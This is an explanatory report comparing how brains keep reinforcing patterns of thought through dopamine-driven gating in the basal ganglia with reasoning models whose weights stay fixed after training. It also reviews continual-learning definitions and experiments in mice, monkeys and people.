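# Lifelong reinforcement of thinking in brains and fixed weights in reasoning models

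## What is being compared: brains that keep learning and models with fixed weights

Reinforcement learning is learning from reward, where an action that turns out better than expected becomes more likely the next time a similar situation comes up. People and animals learn this way, and AI companies use a version of it to train language models. The two differ in when the learning stops. Suppose a physics student checks the units before calculating, catches a mistake, and is praised by a teacher. The following week, the student is a little more likely to check the units first without a reminder. If a user corrects a language model that skipped the same check, the model will probably check units for the rest of that chat. But as the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains, it will begin the next chat with no memory of the correction unless it wrote notes along the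 way.

### How a brain selects a thought

Working memory is the small amount of information that a brain holds active for use in current thinking, such as the intermediate result in a piece of mental arithmetic. Because it holds so little, what gets in matters a great deal. Gating is the decision to let an item into working memory, keep it there, or let it drive the next step. *Strategic Cognitive Sequencing* (Herd, Krueger and colleagues, 2013) describes gating as work shared between two parts of the brain. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, produces candidates for the next thought by association, such as "check the units" or "start multiplying" in the student's case. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, then pass or block each candidate according to how it has related to reward in similar circumstances. While the gate is shut, the prefrontal cortex keeps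 its present contents, fairly well protected from competing inputs. When the gate opens, new content enters and biases what other areas of the cortex do.

On this account the learning happens in the striatum, the input region of the basal ganglia, where signals from the cortex meet the chemical messenger dopamine. Brief changes in dopamine do not track reward as such. They are thought to carry the reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected:

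δ = r − r̂

If the student expected praise worth 0.3 on some scale and got 1, the error is +0.7, and dopamine briefly rises. If the student expected 1 and got 1, the error is zero and there is nothing to learn. If the student expected 1 and got nothing, the error is −1 and dopamine dips. A rise makes the gating choices that came just before it more likely to be repeated, and a dip makes them less likely.

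The reward for thinking is seldom food or money. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into two interacting systems. One learns from experience throughout the animal's life. The other is mostly hardwired and sets the goals and reward signals that shape what the first learns.

### Weights, activity and policy

Brains and artificial neural networks both store what they have learned in the strengths of their connections, called synaptic strengths in a brain and weights in an artificial network. The signals passing through the connections at a given moment are the network's activity. Activity is temporary, while a weight keeps its value until something changes it.

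A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. Its context window is the limited stretch of text it can take in at once, including instructions, the user's messages, any documents, and its own output so far. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a chain of thought before answering.

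A policy is the rule that sets how likely each next action or thought is, in brains and machines alike. It is written π_θ(a | s), the probability of step *a* in situation *s*, given weights θ. For a reasoning model, *a* is the next token and *s* is whatever the context window contains. The user's correction became part of *s*, and the changed *s* led the model to check its units, with the same θ. Such a change in behaviour, which comes from the text in the context window while the weights stay fixed, is called in-context learning. A new chat starts with a fresh *s*, without the correction, and the same θ. Khurram Javed, co-founder of the AI company Oak Lab, makes the same distinction in Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. More context changes a model's state, which training has already prepared it to use in its next prediction, but leaves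 its weights unchanged.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, works on θ. Developers have the model write chains of thought, score the results, and adjust the weights so that the tokens in high-scoring chains become more probable. To call this "selecting a thought by reward, as if it were an action" is simply to describe the procedure, since engineers defined the tokens as the actions and wrote the update rule themselves. (Whether a given run of tokens deserves the name "thought" is open to argument. The algorithm handles only tokens.)

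For brains, the same description is a hypothesis. Herd and colleagues treat the role of the basal ganglia in selecting movements as known, and say that the basal ganglia also select cognitive actions "by hypothesis", through similar mechanisms further forward in the prefrontal cortex. Much of their case is anatomical. The circuits that join the frontal cortex to the basal ganglia look much alike in the areas for movement and for working memory, so a design that selects movements in one area may well select thoughts in the other. They also draw on recordings and behaviour, largely from animals, and on computer simulations of how such circuits could learn a short sequence of steps from a reward that comes only at the end. The simulations can show that a mechanism is good enough for a simple task, but not that a person's brain uses it.

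The schedule of learning also differs. Online learning changes the weights after each experience, whereas batch learning makes one change from many experiences. A student's brain gets its rewards one at a time. Developers train models in batches. One practical reason, according to Javed, is that naively updating a whole model on a single example damages what the model already knew. After training, developers release the model, which then usually runs with fixed weights.

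A language model therefore has two separate kinds of learning, one within the present context and one during training. Brains have no such clean division. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that synapses change over periods from milliseconds to a lifetime, and that episodic memory, the memory for particular events, works over periods from under a minute to far longer. The distinction between weights and activity is exact in a model but only rough in a brain, which matters whenever the two seem to do the same thing but one does it by changing its connections and the other through activity alone.

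### The claim that models stop learning

This report examines the claim that a reasoning model lacks something important that a person has, because the model's reinforcement ends before release. According to this claim, a person's brain keeps reinforcing its own ways of thinking throughout life, through rewards from ordinary activity.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and Javed's co-founder, says in the Sequoia Capital interview that "the weights never change" while large language models talk to people. He finds it strange that anyone expects PhD-level expertise from something that no longer learns. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that many researchers see the lack of continual learning as a big roadblock to general-purpose AI, and perhaps the biggest.

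Byrnes comes closest to asserting both halves of the comparison together. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026) compares human learning within a lifetime to AlphaZero, a program that improved by playing millions of games against itself. Byrnes classes the brain's learning, broadly, as reinforcement learning, and notes that this is his own claim. Both systems have a way of choosing the next action and a rule for permanently changing their weights, and both become more competent the longer they run. Byrnes distinguishes building knowledge in this way from keeping track of information, and argues that no set of scratchpads could replace the 20 years in which a 15-year-old becomes a world expert. Commenters disputed this at length. One argued that a model can write an explanation of a new idea and read it back, and that its stored activity can then do much of what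 changed weights would do.

Sutton's "never" is usually right but too strong for the industry as a whole. In the same conversation, Javed names two exceptions, the Tab and Composer models in the coding tool Cursor, whose weights change in response to data from users.

The claim also differs from a forecast that AI progress will stall. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel complained that laboratories were training models beforehand in skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel, which would be pointless if models would soon learn on the job. By the following November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected superintelligence by 2030. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel still complained that models lack basic learning capabilities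 and that this makes them less productive. These views are compatible because a system that learns poorly on the job can still arrive with enough knowledge to do most of the job, and can still make discoveries.

### Wide and narrow senses of "continual learning"

"Continual learning" is the usual name for what models are said to lack, but writers define it so differently that the same product can have it under one definition and lack it under another. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, give the older and narrow academic definition, which is learning incrementally from a non-stationary stream of data (one whose patterns shift over time). They consider this natural for human brains but very hard for artificial networks, which tend to lose old abilities quickly when they learn something new. According to *Continual Learning Should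 Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025), most research has been even narrower, dealing with networks that learn to recognise new categories while still recognising the old ones, which leaves out much of robotics, for instance.

Some researchers added conditions about resources. The 2018 NeurIPS workshop *Continual Learning* called for resistance to forgetting, a model of fixed size, and only limited direct access to past experience. An agent that searches a complete log of its old chats would fail the last condition, however much it improved.

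*Continual Learning, Not Training* (2025) uses the term "continual learning" broadly, applying it to a system whose weights do not change. The system adapts during use by changing how it coordinates its models. Sutton would drop the word "continual" because he considers all learning continual.

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, defines an agent built on a language model as a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment, that is, while people are using it. This is close to a yes-or-no test, but effectiveness is a matter of degree. It depends on whether the agent updates constantly, learns useful knowledge and capabilities efficiently from those updates, and avoids catastrophically forgetting what it could already do. The updates can be to the weights, the context window, a memory bank, the agent's tools,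 or its scaffold, which is the program that calls the model. A coding agent that saves advice to a file and reads the file at the start of each session therefore qualifies, though as an early and limited case. It would not meet Byrnes's standard for "real" continual learning, which requires lasting changes to the weights.

A middle sense is more useful for a comparison with brains. It means lasting improvement from experience during use, without losing earlier abilities. This definition still leaves out reward and does not specify who has to do the learning.

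### Five properties of lifelong reinforcement

The student's new habit, if the account of gating above is right, has five properties that can serve as a checklist for any method that is supposed to give a model the same thing:

1. A reward met in ordinary use triggers the change.
2. The change outlasts the episode.
3. It alters which thoughts the system selects, and not only what information is available.
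4. Changes build on one another without a fixed limit.
5. The change happens in the individual that had the experience.

"Ordinary use" rules out lessons that developers stage in advance, like the Excel exercises in Patel's complaint, but little else. A user's thanks or a program that finally passes its tests could serve as a reward. The corrected chat clearly fails the requirement of lasting beyond the episode. An episode can be long, though, and a context window that held months of work would keep a correction for a long time before losing it.

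The distinction between selecting thoughts and having information is harder to apply. A student gains information by looking up a conversion factor, but has a new habit if they now think of units before anything else. A note in a model's context window that reads "check the units" is hard to classify because it is only information but changes the model's next steps, as a habit would. A stricter test is whether the model still thinks to check the units without the note.

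Learning "without a fixed limit" has no preset stopping point, and later learning can use or overturn what came earlier. It does not require infinite storage, which no brain has. Javed's example is people who lose proprioception, the sense of the body's position. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet, replacing a policy they had used for decades. For AI agents, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in the LessWrong series, calls updates unbounded if they let an agent drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, that its developers tested before release.

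Cursor's models lack the last property. As Javed understands the process, the company gathers data from thousands or millions of users and makes a single update from the whole batch. A user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's preferences, whereas Javed wants to teach "my version of the model". One of Byrnes's commenters instead treated the whole series of model releases as the learner. On that view, ChatGPT has learned a good deal from the consequences of its mistakes, in large steps and with developers doing much of the work, although the copy that made a particular mistake is not the one that improved.

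## How a reward changes the brain's gating of thoughts

If a student's brain has become a little more likely to bring up units before a calculation, some of its synapses have presumably changed. The most detailed proposal about which ones change, and how, is a computer model called PBWM (prefrontal cortex basal ganglia working memory). *Making working memory work* (O'Reilly and Frank, 2006) objects that theories of how people direct their own thinking often relied on a homunculus, a little person inside the head who already knows what to do. PBWM was meant to replace the homunculus with circuits that learn what to do.

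### From a candidate thought to an outcome

Soni and Frank (2025), in *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, gave a later version of the model a task that psychologists use to measure working memory. The network sees coloured bars one after another, each at its own angle. Then it sees one of the angles without its colour and has to report the colour that went with it. For example, if the first bar is green and upright and the second is red and flat, the correct answer for the upright angle is green.

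The signal for green first reaches the upper layers of the prefrontal cortex, where it will disappear along with the bar unless something holds it. The model divides the prefrontal cortex into stripes, clusters of neurons that can each hold something without disturbing the others.

Each stripe has its own two groups of cells in the striatum, called Go and NoGo cells, which control whether it takes in the green. If the Go cells are more active, they release part of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, from the inhibition that normally keeps it quiet. The thalamus and the cortex then excite each other in a loop, and the deep layers of the stripe go on holding green after the bar has gone. If the NoGo cells are more active, the stripe keeps whatever it had before. The striatal cells also receive the angle of the bar, so the network can learn to use the angle as an address, putting upright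 bars in one stripe and flat bars in another.

When the question comes, a second gate has to open. Other striatal cells determine which stripe drives the answer, and a network that stored green correctly will still output "red" if it reads from the wrong stripe. Soni and Frank call the first decision input gating and the second output gating. The student needs both, because having "check the units" in mind doesn't help if it never affects the next step.

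The network then gets more reward the closer its answer is to the true colour, and a negative reward if the answer is far off. A part of the model called the critic predicts the reward, and the prediction error produces a burst or a dip of dopamine.

Dopamine affects the two groups of cells in opposite ways because they carry different receptors, D1 on the Go cells and D2 on the NoGo cells. A burst of dopamine strengthens the synapses from the cortex onto recently active Go cells, while a dip strengthens those onto NoGo cells. A failure can therefore strengthen the opposing NoGo signal without erasing what the Go cells have learned.

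Reward trains only part of the network. The model learns to turn a stored colour into the right answer by being shown the correct colour, as in ordinary supervised learning. In Herd and colleagues' account, the prefrontal cortex likewise learns its candidates by association and from its errors, which they consider more powerful than the striatum's learning from reward. For example, praise alone could not teach the habit of checking units to a student who has never heard of them.

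### The three-factor rule

The change in a synapse can be written in one line:

Δw = α × e × δ

Here Δw is the change in the synapse's strength, α is a learning rate that sets the size of the steps, e is the eligibility trace, and δ is the reward prediction error. The rule is named for the three events it requires: the sending cell fires, the receiving cell fires, and dopamine changes. The first two together create the trace. If they don't both occur, e is zero and a dopamine burst of any size leaves the synapse unchanged.

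The trace is needed because dopamine washes over many synapses and arrives late. By the time an outcome is known, the signals that opened the gate have ended. A short-lived mark on the synapses that carried them solves the problem, provided it lasts long enough. In the simplest version it fades exponentially,

e(t) = e₀ × exp(−t/τ),

where e₀ is its starting size and τ is the time it takes to fall to about 37% of that. Shindou, Shindou and colleagues, in *A silent eligibility trace enables dopamine-dependent synaptic plasticity for reinforcement learning*, describe such a trace as silent, since the activity leaves a mark that only later dopamine turns into a stronger synapse.

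Yagishita and colleagues (2014), in *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity of dendritic spines*, measured how dopamine's timing affects the growth of dendritic spines, the small bumps on a neuron's branches where many of its synapses sit. A spine generally grows when its synapse strengthens. The researchers used light to separately stimulate the dopamine inputs to striatal cells and the inputs that release glutamate, the messenger that cortical neurons use. Dopamine enlarged the spines only if it came between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the glutamate. An enzyme called protein kinase A also became active inside the thin branches only within this window.

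According to *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (Gerstner and colleagues, 2018), a review of such experiments, Yagishita's group paired a pulse of glutamate with three spikes in the receiving cell, repeated the pairing ten times in about a second, and measured the delay before the dopamine from the start of that second. At the upper limit of 2 seconds, the dopamine therefore arrived only about one second after the activity ended. The team also ran the whole sequence 15 times before measuring the result, so the experiment does not show what a single reward does.

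Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues (2020), in *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity*, specify that the window belongs to striatal cells with D1 receptors, which are the Go cells of PBWM, so it does not give the timing for dopamine dips and NoGo cells. The D1 cells studied also came from the nucleus accumbens, in the lower part of the striatum, whereas accounts of working-memory gating usually point to the upper part. It is only a guess, though a reasonable one, that gates for thoughts have the same window.

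Vautrelle, Coizet and colleagues (2023), in *Sensory Reinforced Corticostriatal Plasticity*, came closer to natural conditions by using signals that travelled through the brain's own pathways. They stimulated the motor cortex of anaesthetised rats with an electrical pulse, to stand in for a movement command, and in the main experiments flashed a light 250 milliseconds after each pulse. Anaesthesia normally stops the flash from reaching the dopamine cells, so the team injected a drug into a visual area of the midbrain to let it through. The striatum then responded more strongly to the same cortical pulse, and drugs that block dopamine receptors reduced this effect but did not abolish it. The flash was not a reward, but unexpected events of many kinds make dopamine cells fire, so "reward prediction error" describes a large part of what these cells signal but probably not all of it.

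### What the simple rule leaves out

Using a single number w for each gate is a simplification. Recordings by Shen and colleagues had shown that whether a synapse strengthens or weakens can depend on which cell fires first, whether the receiving cell has D1 or D2 receptors, and how much dopamine is present. No simple rule of the form "high dopamine strengthens, low dopamine weakens" fits all the combinations. Gurney, Humphries and Redgrave (2015), in *A New Framework for Cortico-Striatal Plasticity*, asked whether such complicated rules could still produce sensible learning in a whole animal.

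In Gurney and colleagues' framework, each pair of spikes adds to a trace that decays over seconds, and the synapse changes continuously according to the trace and the dopamine level at that moment. The two types of cell follow separate rules. At the ordinary background level of dopamine, strengthening and weakening roughly cancel, so the synapses do not drift when nothing of interest is happening. Gurney and colleagues then simulated a rat that learns to press a lever for food and later stops getting the food. Within limits set by the recordings, they chose settings that reproduced the changes they had predicted in both types of cell. The simulation therefore shows that the rules can produce those changes, but not that rats use these exact values.

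In the simulation of the rat's unlearning, the inputs to the D1 cells weakened and the inputs to the D2 cells strengthened when the food stopped, so the animal actively suppressed the lever press. If the rat had learned to press in one place and unlearned it in another, pressing partly returned when it went back to the first place, as it does in real animals. This happened because some synapses that carried signals specific to the first place had been inactive in the second and had kept their strength. Nobody has shown that gates for thoughts work the same way. If they do, an old habit of thinking could survive for a long time, even though newer learning usually suppresses it.

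A harder problem is that a teacher's praise seldom comes within two seconds of the thought that earned it. Even in Soni and Frank's task, the mark left by storing green must last while other bars go by, and at the pace of a human experiment that could easily exceed the measured window. Herd and colleagues describe two ways around this. One is for the critic to learn which situations usually lead to reward, so that dopamine responds to the promising situation itself. The standard formula for this, from a method called temporal difference learning, is (leaving out a discount for delay)

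δ = r + V(next) − V(now),

where V is the reward expected from a situation. Suppose that noticing a mismatch in the units has often led to a correct answer, so that noticing one lifts the student's expectation from 0.3 to 0.8. The error is then +0.5 at that moment, before anybody has said a word, and the trace is still fresh.

The other way is to keep the earlier choices in working memory until the result is known. Herd and colleagues simulated an agent that moved through a series of rooms, choosing left or right in each. Rewards came only in the last row, and only some of the time. To learn the best route, the network had to hold a short history of its choices so that the final success or failure could still affect what it learned about them. Both solutions depend on earlier learning, about what tends to lead to reward or about what is worth remembering. A beginner has less of both, and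 would probably learn more slowly from the same delayed praise.

### A worked example

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with one gate and no delay. Let w be the strength of the gate that admits "check the units", and let the probability that it opens be

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w)),

so that w = 0 gives an even chance. Let V be the reward the student expects, starting at 0.5, and let the learning rate be 0.2 for both w and V. To keep things simple, the student uses the gate on every trial and the trace is always 1. After each outcome, the error is δ = r − V, and both w and V move by 0.2 × δ. The student is praised twice and then, on the third problem, checks the units and gets nothing for it.

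| Trial | Reward | Expected reward before | Error | Gate strength after | Probability of opening after | Expected reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.100 | 0.525 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.60 | +0.40 | 0.180 | 0.545 | 0.680 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.68 | −0.68 | 0.044 | 0.511 | 0.544 |

The second reward raises w less than the first because the student had come to expect more. For the same reason, the failure lowers w by more than either success raised it, though the gate still ends up slightly more likely to open than it was at the start. A delay would make these changes smaller. If the trace had faded to half its size before the first reward arrived, w would have risen only to 0.05 and the probability to about 0.512.

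The policy changed after every outcome, so the third choice came from different numbers than the first. The rule does not separate training from use. The brain learns from solving each problem and starts the next one with the altered gate.

Soni and Frank's simulations had a training phase for convenience. Their networks began with random weights and went through 500 rounds of 100 trials, by which time their gating strategies had largely stopped changing. People can do the same task with little or no practice, which Soni and Frank explain by saying that people acquire general gating habits as they grow up and then only fine-tune them for the task at hand. Childhood could then be called a training phase, although the same learning rule would continue to operate after it. How much an adult's gating still changes in practice remains an open question.

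### When dopamine is out of balance

Continuing to learn from reward does not guarantee continued improvement. Soni and Frank tested this by varying the sizes of dopamine bursts and dips independently and running 80 networks at each setting.

With two colours to remember and two stripes to hold them, the networks did best when bursts and dips had about equal force. With three or four colours, they did best when bursts had somewhat more force than dips. Successes were rarer in the harder task, so the networks needed to learn as much as they could from each one.

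If the dopamine dips had too strong an effect, the networks began "giving up", as Soni and Frank call it. Suppose a network correctly stores green in the first stripe but reads its answer from the second. The answer is wrong, so dopamine dips, which makes both decisions less likely in future, including the correct one. When there are more colours than stripes, even a network with a good strategy often has to guess, and the dips add up. The NoGo cells gradually become dominant, and stripes stay empty on trials where storing something would have helped. Soni and Frank think this resembles brain recordings in which prefrontal activity rises with the number of items, then drops sharply once a person has too many to remember.

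Some of the networks could partly compensate by chunking, which means storing similar items as one. Such a network can merge two shades of green in a single stripe, which loses a little precision but leaves the other stripe free. The merged stripe is also used more often, so there are more chances to reward its use and its gate is easier to train. These networks tolerated unbalanced dopamine better, but they also failed when the dips were sufficiently larger than the bursts.

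Adding storage helped less than one might expect. With four colours to remember, a network with eight stripes and no chunking recalled the exact colour no more often than a chunking network with two stripes. During recall it read from an average of 2.53 stripes at once, against 1.08 for the networks with two, and so mixed the right colour with others. A reward strengthens every recently used gate, whether or not it helped, so when there are more gates, more of them get credit by accident. Soni and Frank suggest, somewhat speculatively by their own account, that people can hold only a few items in mind because managing more would be too hard to learn, not because the prefrontal cortex lacks room.

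They also suggest that unbalanced dopamine could explain some of the working memory problems in Parkinson's disease, ADHD and schizophrenia. The study included no patients, so this remains a proposal. The simulations do show that the same rule that builds a useful habit can undo it after a run of failures the habit didn't cause.

### Does the striatum open the gate?

According to PBWM, the striatum should be active when something new enters working memory. A brain scanner can check this, at least roughly. Trutti, Sjoerds and colleagues (2025) looked for this activity in *Investigating working memory updating processes of the human subcortex using 7T MRI*. They used a 7-tesla scanner, stronger than the 3-tesla one used for an earlier result, and chose settings to pick up signals from small structures deep in the brain. They recruited 37 volunteers and excluded the data of two.

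The volunteers did the reference-back task. On each trial they saw an X or an O in a coloured frame, and said whether it matched the letter in the most recent earlier red frame. If the current frame was red, they also had to remember the new letter for later comparisons, and if it was blue, they kept the old one in mind. To isolate gate opening, the researchers subtracted brain activity on red trials that followed a red trial from activity on red trials that followed a blue one. They used a separate comparison to isolate substitution, the replacement of one remembered letter by another.

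People were slower and made more errors when they switched from blue to red, taking 0.916 seconds on average compared with 0.856 when red followed red. The cortex was also more active during the switch, mainly in frontal and parietal areas, but the striatum was not. For both the left and right striatum, the data were about five times as likely if gate opening produced no activity there as if it produced some, which statisticians would usually call moderate evidence that there was no effect.

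During substitution, by contrast, the researchers found moderate evidence of activity in the striatum on both sides of the brain, along with activity in parts of the midbrain that contain dopamine cells. They concluded that the basal ganglia may be more involved in changing the contents of working memory, and in staying ready to change them, than in opening a gate.

An earlier study by Nir-Cohen and colleagues, with the 3-tesla scanner, had found striatal activity during gate opening in the same task. The results also differ on readiness, since Nir-Cohen's group found no activity below the cortex on repeated red trials and Trutti's group found a good deal. A stronger magnet should in principle detect more, but Trutti and colleagues had fewer trials, which they say may have hidden a weak signal. They also averaged over the whole striatum, which could have missed activity confined to one part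 of it.

The researchers' most important caveat is that the comparison does not fully capture gating in PBWM. A red frame after a blue one signals a possible update, but half the time the letter is the same as the one already in memory, so nothing new has to go in. The model's gate is also closed by default. If it opened for red frames, it should open for all of them, including those that follow another red frame, and subtracting one kind of red trial from the other would then remove the activity the researchers were looking for. Substitution, in which new content replaces old, seems closer to the gate opening in the model, and the striatum was active during it.

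So the study is evidence against the idea that the striatum switches working memory into a general state of openness, but much weaker evidence against PBWM. It also barely tests the learning half of the model, because the participants were not learning a new gating habit from reward, and the scanner tracked changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity in general and cannot identify dopamine. The evidence for the timing of the trace comes from experiments on striatal cells, while the evidence for gating comes from people remembering letters. No experiment described so far has followed one reward from a dopamine burst to a changed synapse to a different thought.

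### Which thoughts need a gate

Some information may enter working memory without passing through a gate. In an earlier experiment, Kessler and colleagues asked people to name each letter while remembering the latest one in a red frame. People were faster when the frame was red and they had to store the letter than when it was blue and they did not. This is hard to explain if storing requires an extra step. But when people had to remember two letters, one for a frame on the left and one for a frame on the right, they were slower when they had to store a letter than when they did not.

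Kessler and Verschooren (2025), in *Working memory updating for free items and for item-to-context bindings*, propose that paying enough attention to a letter to respond to it brings it into working memory. On a blue trial, the extra work is removing it afterwards. Two letters are harder because a person must also remember which belongs where. The link between an item and its place or role is called a binding, and they think bindings, rather than the items themselves, need a gate.

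Their evidence comes from response times in the reference-back task. Earlier studies had found that closing the gate took more effort than opening it, but only when the pauses between letters were short. That result is odd if the gate is closed by default. Kessler and Verschooren ran the task with pauses of 1 and 4 seconds, first with 20 students and then with 39. They traced most of the difference to trials in which a letter that did not match the standard appeared in a blue frame twice in a row. Clearing an unwanted letter takes up to about a second, so after a short pause the letter was still in mind when it reappeared. People then answered unusually quickly, which made the trials compared with these look slow. In the first experiment, closing the gate after such a letter appeared to add 371 milliseconds to response times with the short pause and 201 with the long one. In the second, it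 appeared to add 412 and 156.

The researchers noticed this pattern only after examining the results of the first experiment. It appeared again in the second, but a broader statistical test of whether the effect differed across all possible sequences of answers was no longer significant. They did not measure brain activity, so the proposal describes a gate's function but not its location in the brain.

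It is compatible with much of PBWM, whose stripes already tie each colour to an angle. It also offers a reason for the pattern in the 7-tesla study, since replacing the remembered letter means giving a new letter the role of standard, while a change from blue to red may not reassign that role. It drops the idea that everything in working memory had to pass through a gate. For the student, seeing "km/h" may be enough to bring units to mind. The gate would matter for giving "check the units" the role of next step and keeping it in that role while the numbers compete for attention. If that is right, the praise trains what the student does with the thought more than whether the thought occurs.

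## Evidence that adult brains go on reinforcing patterns of thought

According to the gating account, a rewarded thought should come back more often. A direct test would reward one thought in an adult, leave similar thoughts unrewarded, and check which of them kept returning over the following years. This is hard because a single thought is difficult to detect from outside, and the reward would have to arrive within a second or two if the window that Yagishita's group measured applies. Researchers have instead tested parts of the idea. They have rewarded chosen patterns of brain activity in animals, and in people they have mostly trained working memory for a few weeks and looked for changes in the striatum.

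### Rewarding a pattern of brain activity

In 1898 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed what became known as the law of effect, which holds that animals tend to repeat actions that have led to reward. In *Evidence for a neural law of effect*, Athalye, Santos and colleagues (2018) tested whether brain activity follows a similar rule. They implanted electrodes in the motor cortex of 16 mice and, in each animal, arbitrarily assigned a handful of neurons to two groups. Every half second, a computer compared the activity of the groups and played one of seven tones. The pitch fell when the first group became more active and the second less, and rose when the opposite happened. In ten of the mice, reaching the lowest tone triggered light pulses that made dopamine cells in the midbrain fire. The other six mice received the same light, but their dopamine cells lacked the protein needed to respond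 to it.

The highest tone served as a second control. At the start it was as rare as the lowest tone, but it never led to dopamine. The team also recorded each mouse's spontaneous activity before every session to estimate how often each tone would come up by chance.

From the second of four daily sessions onward, the ten mice reached the lowest tone more often than chance predicted (P = 0.001 in that session and below 0.00001 in the next two). The six control mice never did so more often than chance. But the ten mice differed widely. Five clearly preferred the rewarded pattern in both of the last two sessions. The other five, as a group, produced it more often but did not come to prefer it to the unrewarded pattern.

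In the five good learners, the activity of the neurons that controlled the tone increasingly rose and fell together, in a pattern that matched the contrast the computer was measuring. Other recorded neurons did not change this way. Across the ten mice, the growth in coordination correlated strongly with learning by the last session (r = 0.86). So the reward seems to have reshaped the activity as well as making it more frequent.

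The timing only just fits the three-factor rule, because the dopamine began 1.5 seconds after the target pattern, near the upper end of Yagishita's window. The mice heard the target tone in the meantime, so they may also have learned to value the tone, much as the critic in PBWM learns to value a promising situation. Athalye and colleagues suggest that both kinds of learning took place, in different parts of the striatum. They doubt that dopamine acted directly on the motor cortex, because they stimulated the opposite side of the brain and saw no change in average firing rates.

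An earlier experiment by Koralek and colleagues provides independent evidence that the striatum is involved. Rodents learned to control a tone with activity in their motor cortex to obtain a reward. As they improved, activity in the striatum became closely tied to activity in the cortex. The researchers then removed a receptor that synapses in the striatum need in order to change, and this disrupted the learning. *What learning theories can teach us in designing neurofeedback treatments* takes the result as evidence that plasticity between cortex and striatum underlies abstract skills as well as physical ones. (Some of that plasticity may occur after practice, since *Coupling between motor cortex and striatum increases during sleep* reports that the connection strengthens in rats while they sleep.) Koralek's group also varied the value of the reward and its link to the pattern of cortical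 activity. The animals' responses showed that they were producing the pattern deliberately to get the reward, not out of habit.

Reinforcement also shapes movement. Santos, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Corticostriatal dynamics encode the refinement of specific behavioral variability during skill learning*, rewarded mice for pressing a lever in faster and faster sequences. The speed of the sequences became more consistent and their duration less consistent, and the gain in consistency required plasticity between cortex and striatum. Reward can therefore refine one feature of a behavior without refining another. Praise would have to be similarly selective to strengthen "check the units" without strengthening everything else the student was doing. In people, Vassiliadis, Beanato and colleagues (2024), in *Non-invasive stimulation of the human striatum disrupts reinforcement learning of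 motor skills*, found that stimulating the striatum interfered with learning motor skills through reinforcement.

A pattern in the motor cortex is very different from a thought. Athalye's group found no visible movement that the reward had strengthened, but could not completely rule out very subtle movements. Direct stimulation of dopamine cells is also an unusual reward. Zuckerman Institute's *In Pursuit of Pleasure, Brain Learns to Hit the Repeat Button* describes its effect as a "feel-good sensation", although the experiment could measure only what the mice repeated, not what they felt.

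Experiments with monkeys have used juice as the reward instead. In *Selective modulation of cortical population dynamics during neuroprosthetic skill learning*, Zippi, You and colleagues (2022) studied two monkeys that moved a cursor, one with 15 neurons and the other with 10. Coordination grew mainly among the neurons that controlled the cursor, though the increase was statistically clear in only one monkey. *What learning theories can teach us in designing neurofeedback treatments* describes an experiment in which Schafer and Moore gave monkeys juice for raising or lowering activity in the frontal eye field, an area that helps direct attention. The monkeys learned to do both, and their selective visual attention improved. Since attention affects what reaches working memory, this is probably the nearest animal equivalent to the student's case.

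### Reinforcement when nobody offers a reward

Most thinking happens without a teacher. In *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*, Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2023) studied what dopamine does when an animal has no task. They put mice in an empty, dark arena for half an hour at a time. A depth camera and a machine-learning program divided the animals' movements into 37 common "syllables", such as a turn, a pause or a rise onto the hind legs. The syllables had a median length of 0.4 seconds. In 14 mice, a fluorescent sensor tracked dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part of the striatum.

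Dopamine rose by varying amounts during nearly every syllable. A mouse used a syllable more over the next several minutes if the rise had been unusually large, and less if it had been small. The size of the rise had little relation to how often the mouse used the neighbouring syllables. These natural fluctuations were nearly as large as the response to an unexpected piece of chocolate (2.12 against 2.36 in standardised units), although the chocolate figure comes from only ten events.

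This correlation could have had other explanations, so the team also triggered dopamine release artificially, at roughly natural strength, whenever a mouse performed a chosen syllable. The mice soon used the syllable more, and still did so in two later sessions without stimulation. As in Athalye's experiment, only some of the mice learned. Those whose everyday behaviour had most closely followed their natural dopamine release also tended to learn best from the artificial release (r = 0.51).

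Dopamine also had a briefer effect, making the mouse's next moves harder to predict for a few seconds after a large rise. A simulated agent that learned to seek dopamine best reproduced the order of the animals' syllables when dopamine both strengthened what had just happened and added a little variety to what came next. This combination would be useful for a learner that has to find good habits on its own.

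This experiment comes closer than any of the others to the first of the five properties, a reward met in ordinary use, because the dopamine signal arose inside the animal while it was exploring. The meaning of the signal is much less certain. It may have marked an unexpected action, sight or smell, or it may have come from the system that plans movements. Markowitz and colleagues also consider it possible, though unlikely, that the brain was treating random fluctuations as reward. If dopamine can reinforce whatever it coincides with, continuing reinforcement does not necessarily improve thinking.

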